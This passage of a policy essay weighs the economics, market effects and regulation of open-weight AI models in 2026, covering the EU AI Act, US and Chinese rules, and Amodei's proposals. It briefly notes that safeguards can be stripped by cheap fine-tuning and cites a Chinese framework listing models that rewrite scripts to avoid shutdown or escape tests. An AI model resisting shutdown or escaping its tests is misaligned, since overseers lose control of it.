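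That estimate is an upper limit. It leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts can be high, and extrapolates from data on about 1 per cent of the market. It also treats models with equal benchmark scores as equally useful. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), the founder of one start-up said that saving a few dollars wasn't worth spending two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

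Open models may save money even for people who never use them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that closed developers cut their prices measurably after each major open release. Prices were already falling fast, so the timing doesn't prove that open models caused every cut, but it is what one would expect from competition.

Low prices alone did little to win customers in 2025. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with less than 1 per cent more use. OpenRouter attributes the surge in 2026 to open models becoming good enough to work as agents, which use huge numbers of tokens. So the customers who moved wanted models that were both cheap and highly capable, and safety rules are most likely to cover such models.

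### Control, small languages and poorer countries

Companies that adapt an open model can stop depending on a closed one. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for document reviews that it previously ran on Claude. The legal technology company Harvey trained its model Tenet on top of Kimi K3 and says Tenet beat the leading American models on complex legal tasks.

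Open weights also protect customers from price increases by the model's developer. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla. Customers who objected could pay another company to run the same weights, whereas customers of a closed model would have to pay the higher price or rebuild their product around a different model.

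Fewer companies use this freedom than the signatories' argument might suggest. Only 10 per cent of the AI developers in Menlo's survey trained models further, and 91 per cent of those relied on an outside partner. A company that uses an open model hosted by another firm still hands its data to that firm. Mozilla's own survey found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because they are harder to run.

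Open models may be the only option for people whom commercial developers neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without them, communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

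These are only examples, and no figure comparable to Nagle and Yue's seems to exist for the total benefit to poorer countries. They suggest that small, specialised models are the most useful for this purpose, since a clinic that can't afford a reliable internet connection also can't afford the eight top Nvidia chips that a large model can need.

### Do open models spread power?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the score for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which looks like strong evidence that competition is working.

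Menlo's figures, by contrast, show that spending became more concentrated in the year that open models' use grew fastest. Anthropic's share of companies' spending on model APIs rose from 40 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2026, and OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 per cent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. The concentration score rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100. Spending overstates the position of expensive suppliers, but it also funds the training of their next models. Open weights have given customers more choice but have not so far weakened the two closed developers with the largest shares.

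The open side of the market has powerful companies too. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for 12.9 billion dollars and promised to keep its site open. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia couldn't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it would own the main site where they look for new models, and it already sells most of the chips that run those models.

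### What each measure costs

**Testing** is hardest on small developers because much of its cost is fixed. If a full set of worst-case tests costs $1 million, it adds about 0.3 per cent to the budget of a $300 million model but doubles the budget of a $1 million one. That expense might lead some developers to stop publishing weights. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers who publish are already counting on later gains.

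The usual answer is to exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities, which Anthropic says recent industry proposals would do. This exemption would cover the Māori broadcaster. It might not cover Harvey, which is small compared with Moonshot AI but has a very capable model because it started from Kimi K3. A sensible rule would let such a company rely on tests of the original model and test only for changes its own training might have caused.

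**Delay** mostly postpones the benefits of open release, but it does so for every model. If Moonshot AI had held back Kimi K3's weights for six months from July 2026, it would have released them in January 2027, more than two months after the stronger K3.1 Pro was ready. Harvey could not have built Tenet by August. Under such a rule, outside researchers without vetted access would always be studying models half a year older than the ones in use. A delay of a few weeks would do very little harm by comparison.

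**Data filtering** makes a model less useful to scientists who work on the removed subject. An HIV researcher, for instance, would want a model trained on the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues filtered out. Where the missing data is public, a legitimate laboratory can put it back as cheaply as they did, so the filter does little harm to science. It also offers little protection, because others can put the data back too. The loss to science is greater when the data is scarce, or when a developer removes a whole field to be safe.

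A ban on open release would harm research and competition more than any other measure, and its effect depends on which developers it covers. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing weights, users elsewhere could download Chinese models, which most of them already prefer. The United States would lose influence over how developers build and test open models, and the ban would barely hinder criminals because they could download the Chinese models too.

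A ban on using Chinese models would instead hurt American businesses. Open models processed about 2,900 trillion tokens a month by September 2026, according to 观察者网's account of the Menlo report. Moving all of that use to closed models at average prices would cost an extra $1.7 billion a month, or about $20 billion a year. The real cost would be lower, since some companies would use fewer tokens, pick a cheap closed model or switch to an American open one. But this measure has the weakest safety case of the four, because the people who would obey the ban are unlikely to misuse the models.

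### Would rules for only the most capable models spare the rest?

Supporters of limits often reply that nobody proposes to restrict ordinary open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* covers only models near the frontier in some dangerous area, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would restrict a release only where there is a credible threat of misuse. On this view, limits would prevent a few releases while preserving nearly all the benefits of openness.

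Download figures support this. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75 per cent of downloads, and that the most popular models are well below the frontier. Most safeguard research in this field and nearly all work on small languages would continue unchanged.

But download counts are a poor measure of use. Spending by American companies shows the opposite pattern, with 61 per cent of their spending on open models going to Moonshot AI's Kimi models alone. A narrow rule would cover models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. Even a rule that covered only Moonshot AI's best models could therefore affect more than half of this spending.

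Moonshot AI could still sell those customers access to its models at a low price, so they would keep much of the saving. But under the rule they could no longer choose a host, use the model privately or adapt it freely. Moonshot AI could also raise its prices more easily, because hosts would no longer compete to offer its models.

The number of models a narrow rule covers also depends on how it sets the threshold. If the rule applies to models near the current frontier, developers can release each one openly once the frontier has moved on, so the rule only delays release. If the threshold is a fixed level of danger, more models reach it every year, including smaller ones, so a rule that affects a few giant models in 2026 could soon apply to models that fit on a laptop. Society could then keep the benefits of open release only by raising the threshold as its defences improved.

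## What can governments require of open models?

A government can ban companies on its territory from publishing a model's weights and ban its businesses from using a foreign model. It has much less control over people who download weights that a foreign company has published. In 2026 this is mainly a problem for the United States and Europe, because most of the leading open-weight models come from China.

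Governments have some leverage over foreign developers. A developer that sells a service in Europe could lose its customers there if it breaks the law, and hosting sites and cloud companies have to obey the law wherever they do business. Governments can therefore push a model out of ordinary commercial use. But a criminal who already has a copy can keep using it, so a rule may be easy to enforce and still do little to prevent misuse.

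### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers any developer that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that publishing a model on Hugging Face counts as making it available. The Act exempts open models from some duties, unless they pose "systemic risk", its term for the danger of serious and widespread harm from the most capable models.

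| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
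| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after:

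10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot AI trained a much earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so its newest model very probably exceeds the threshold. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

A developer qualifies for the lighter duties only if its licence is free and open-source. *Mitigating Cyber Risk* warned in 2025 that this condition was ambiguous. If it required developers to release training data, hardly any open-weight model would qualify, and if downloadable weights were enough, some risky models might escape scrutiny. The Act partly resolves this by requiring public weights and information about the model's design and use, but not the training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also disqualify licences that limit users to research or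 set special terms for very large companies. Meta's Llama licence would probably fail because it has special terms for such companies.

#### When someone else changes the model

Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

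Removing safeguards takes far less compute than that. The heaviest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens. On a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/18,000 of the threshold. The rule makes sense for a company that largely retrains a model, and it exempts a hospital that fine-tunes one on its notes. But someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result also has no duties under this part of the Act, though criminal law may still apply.

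#### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

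Ordering a developer to withdraw an open-weight model does little more than remove the official download page. The Commission therefore has most influence before a release, and over developers that want to do business in Europe. A developer that earns little there can exclude Europeans, as Meta did when its Llama 4 licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models. Such a licence keeps law-abiding companies from using a model but does not stop criminals.

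Because many standard precautions stop working after release, *Mitigating Cyber Risk* proposes that regulators focus on specific dangerous capabilities, such as writing working exploits, and put duties like watermarking on applications rather than models. It also suggests a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they test and document their models properly. That would encourage careful developers to keep publishing. But if the required tests were weak, a developer who passed them would be protected even after a disastrous release.

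### The United States

American law regulates published weights much less. In January 2025 the government issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule did not cover models with published weights. The next administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found in August that nothing had replaced the rule and that Washington had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

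RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable. Nobody could carry out the same order for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it is an open model.

The most discussed idea in 2026 has been a ban on Chinese open-weight models. According to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, the Trump administration floated a ban, and American technology companies large and small objected. The version Amodei responded to in July would bar American businesses from using the models. Cheung and Wang also mention proposals to label models by country of origin.

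A ban would be expensive for those businesses, and its scope would be hard to define. Harvey's Tenet is an American product built from Kimi K3. Treating Tenet as Chinese would extend the ban to much of American software, while exempting it would let companies avoid the ban by fine-tuning a Chinese model. Hugging Face's records of which models were built from which are too poor to settle most cases. A narrow rule for sensitive government systems may be easier to justify, because a hidden fault planted in a model could do great damage there, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a law firm or a delivery company.

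California tried a different approach with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. *Mitigating Cyber Risk* objects that such broad liability favours closed models, because an open-weight developer can't see or control what users do. That developer does lack control, but chose to give it up by releasing the weights. A fairer version might hold developers responsible for what they could have discovered before release, such as how easily a model's refusals can be removed, but not for every later use.

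Any American law that requires approval before release would raise a similar question about what the approval covers. DeepSeek's policy distinguishes between a hosted service and a download. A law without that distinction could let a developer test a model behind filters and then publish it without them.

### Amodei's three measures

Dario Amodei, who opposed a ban on Chinese models, described two fears in his statement for Anthropic. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the models are open, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be trained in secret for China's army and security services. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, which open weights may make worse. He proposes three measures, and only the third deals directly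 with open release.

#### Chip controls

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so he argues that it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. These restrictions would also slow the training of models outside the reach of American law.

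China has far less computing power than America. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share imply about 14 per cent. The four biggest American technology companies spent at least 350 billion dollars on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than 40 billion.

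The main objection is that the shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call chip controls a modest and defensible way to protect a lead in innovation. But they consider them a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Chip controls may preserve the lead Amodei cares about most while doing little about misuse.

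They may even encourage open release, because a company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can publish its weights and let others run them. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to meet demand while training their next models. Cheung and Wang add that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the leading models, which helps them replace Nvidia. Liang says it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

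An article in Lawfare objects more generally to American trade restrictions and sanctions because they limit what goes into Chinese AI without changing the rewards for producing it. While American policymakers debated penalties, Beijing's city government was handing out vouchers for computing time and other local governments were offering subsidies. However, developers can't use subsidies to buy chips that nobody will sell them, so the objection is stronger where smuggling is easy or Chinese chips are good enough.

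#### Action against distillation

Amodei also wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, though he doesn't specify them. He argues that it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow and brings them to within a few months of the American frontier. His position is close to that of the companies that signed the July letter, which also want targeted legal and commercial rules.

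Distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use. Thousands of programming questions may come from a company copying the model or from one using it to write software. A distiller can spread its requests over many accounts and buy access through middlemen in other countries. Closed developers could respond with stricter identity checks, but honest customers would bear much of the inconvenience. An overly broad rule could also outlaw common research practices, such as training a small model on a large one's answers with the owner's permission.

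Distillation from an open-weight model is even harder to prevent, because the developer has no user account to close. Once one company publishes a model distilled from Claude, others can distil that model on their own machines. Enforcement can therefore, at best, make the first copy slower and more expensive to produce. A delay of a few months would be useful if defenders took advantage of it, but nobody has measured how much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation.

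#### Mandatory testing

Amodei's last proposal is to require developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, rather than lawmakers deciding this in advance. He believes there is nearly a consensus on this approach, since the Trump administration had moved in this direction and some industry proposals would treat models the same regardless of their country of origin.

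Of the three measures, a legal duty to test fits the problem best, but it is of little use until somebody decides which results should stop a release. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly, and it found large differences in practice between developers and between countries.

A test of the weights alone can also miss part of the danger. In Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says much of it comes from the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including an agent's permissions. This is a good reason to regulate companies that deploy agents, but a weaker reason to leave the weights untested, because an attacker can build a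 scaffold and usually can't train the model.

The most serious objection to a national test is that it would not apply abroad. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. Amodei agrees and says that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this is possible because a biological weapon made with AI would harm China too.

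A country could require its hosting sites and cloud companies to offer only tested models, wherever the developer is based. This would give foreign developers a reason to have their models tested and would make untested models harder to find or run in the cloud. It would not stop someone from running their own copy of an untested model on their own machine.

### Why China supports open models

The Chinese government has encouraged open source since before today's chatbots existed. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the 2021 five-year plan prioritized having institutions publish their code to speed up science and technology. In July 2026, Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness", a phrase that Webster traces to a 2017 plan.

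Cheung and Wang describe several of the Chinese government's aims that open weights now serve. Developers around the world improve Chinese models at no cost to China. Poorer countries get capable models, and Zhang Huibin, a Chinese legal scholar, expects them to adopt Chinese technical standards along with the software. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

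There is also a security argument for openness. A Chinese ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access. The American order of 12 June shows why a government might worry about losing access.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish weights. A Zhipu executive said Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from China, so Chinese companies have to publish weights to enter the American market. But Chinese developers disagree about whether to publish weights, sometimes within one company. Moonshot AI's researchers told The Strategist's writer that they favoured openness, while its marketing staff wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max.

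### China's security rules

The most detailed official statement of the risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it in September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Its stated purpose is to build consensus on good practice, so it guides companies without creating legal duties.

The framework describes weaknesses in both open and closed models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can update every copy. A closed model's safeguards follow one company's rules, which outsiders can't properly audit and users can't adjust. The framework also lists dangers that Western researchers would recognise, including the spread of cyberattack skills, models that rewrite a script to avoid shutdown, and models that break out of a test and into real systems.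 *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) observed that the 2025 edition already showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and matches the precautions to the grade. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state media report on the framework's main points, says companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. An official quoted there describes a combination of self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. This approach suits a hosted service better than a downloadable model, because the grade depends on uses that the developer of an open-weight model can't see.

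China's binding rules also apply mainly to services. Webster describes the country's regulations for generative AI hosted in China as unusually developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. China's 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but Concordia AI concluded in *AI Safety in China #23* that the clause created no new binding duties for developers.

#### The export rules of October 2026

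On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, for instance of systems that write and alter malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of that technology. Exporters would need a licence for technology that uses AI to search for software vulnerabilities and, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports, for models with more than 2 trillion weights.

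Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 are both above that size. But the draft makes generous exceptions for open release, which Xie Xiyao and Huang Taoming explain for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026):

- **Technology that is already public**, through open-source release or academic papers, falls outside the controls.
- **Future open-source releases** get an automatic licence, almost as soon as the exporter applies.
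- **Access through an API, website or app** does not count as exporting the model.
- **Installing a restricted model on machines abroad** does count, though a company that uses its own foreign data centre can also get an automatic licence.

The draft therefore treats selling a large model privately to a foreign company more strictly than giving the same model to everyone. This fits a policy of supporting open source while keeping unpublished technology in the country, though it looks odd as a safety rule. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

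The draft could still matter later because it would set up a licensing system. If the government became worried about a particular kind of model, it could start examining applications instead of granting licences automatically. However, the size limit is a poor guide to danger, because a developer could stay below it with a model of 1.9 trillion weights, and smaller models keep getting better at the same tasks.

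Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This includes exports already under way and the licensing of Chinese technology for use abroad, according to the notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the notice, so the temporary registration requirement did not prevent the release of a model with advanced hacking skills.

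### Will Beijing restrict open release?

In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to RANE, the limits might cover open-weight as well as closed models, and officials considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Policy analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) said that a change in the rules might be imminent.

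Some Chinese scholars want rules restricting which models can be openly released. At a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation, which Cheung and Wang describe. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, her rule would cover every strong programming model, since all of them can find flaws.

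An engineer at Zhipu took the opposite view, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security because few people have the hardware to run them on a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. He underestimates how much hardware people can rent, since a gang doesn't need enough to serve millions of users to attack a hospital in Shanghai.

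Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could cause a clampdown. He doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the government already watches the platforms they would have to use to organise. In August he inferred from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not yet found the risk unacceptable. The October draft and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that they still held this view in November. They might change it quickly if someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on a Chinese target, but the model's weights would already be widely available by then.

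### Restriction or resilience?

These national debates reflect a disagreement about whether governments should try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, or accept that they will spread and strengthen society against them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the second approach, resilience, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

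Narayanan and Kapoor compare controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get or replace. AI has no similar bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rivals, especially states, can match a frontier model within months.

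Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that wanted to deny everyone a capability would have to restrict open-weight models, then restrict access to capable closed ones, and license each release. As the techniques spread, it would need further powers, perhaps even over where researchers may work. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They also consider the strategy brittle, because a technical breakthrough that made training much cheaper would defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

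They support this with the history of encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring all of it to include a way in for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history shows how hard it is to contain published software and how much a government can lose by trying. It is less useful for judging the dangers of open models, because encryption mostly protects people and could not have helped anyone start a pandemic.

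Narayanan and Kapoor's example from computer security is a closer comparison. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report bugs, improving browsers and operating systems, and learning to patch faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk in the next one.

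#### The case for limits at the frontier

AI has no exact equivalent of uranium, but supporters of limits can reasonably point to advanced chips as a bottleneck. Training the very best models takes enormous numbers of them, and only a few companies can make or afford them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against limits holds for a capability that has existed for a year, but less clearly for one that appeared last month, when perhaps three or four developers have it and governments know who they are. Even a temporary limit on the most advanced models could be useful. Toner's adaptation buffer rests on the same reasoning, although she rejects permanent non-proliferation.

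They can also argue that society is not yet resilient enough. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders of synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps in these defences. But biological defences still have large gaps, and governments that wait for proof of harm might not act until a pandemic has started.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience. They say this is because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. This explains why restriction appeals to governments, but it also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, which depends on governments doing something they say governments do badly.

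The two sides disagree less about the next few years than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government tests before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. Few supporters of limits think limits can hold back a capability for decades. The dispute is mainly over whether a government should be able to forbid a release after a bad test result. If it can't, a developer can publish a model that everyone knows to be dangerous. But this power would let officials decide which software people may share, and they may not give it up when the emergency is over.

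### What the United States and China have agreed

Limits on frontier models would work much better if both the United States and China applied them, since nearly all the strongest models come from those two countries. Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing during a state visit from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more practical dialogue between the two governments. Concordia AI reported the launch of that dialogue on 22 May. Trump and Xi met again in the United States in late September, and AI safety was expected to be on the agenda.

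According to AsiaOne, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI that month and a channel for informing each other about incidents. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps limits the release of weights or commits either country to test models before publication.

The incident channel could still be useful for open models. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack an American power company, Washington could ask for the developer's help in understanding the model, and Beijing could explain that it was not behind the attack. The channel would depend on investigators identifying the model the attackers had used, which they often can't do.

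An agreement on testing would be harder to reach, but open weights make part of it easier to verify. A government needs permission to inspect a rival's closed model, but it can download a published one and test it thoroughly, as the American and British institutes did with GLM-5.2. Each country could therefore check after release whether the other's developers had reported their results honestly. Stopping a dangerous release would require testing before publication. Either a Chinese developer would have to trust foreign testers with its unpublished weights, or both governments would have to accept each other's results.
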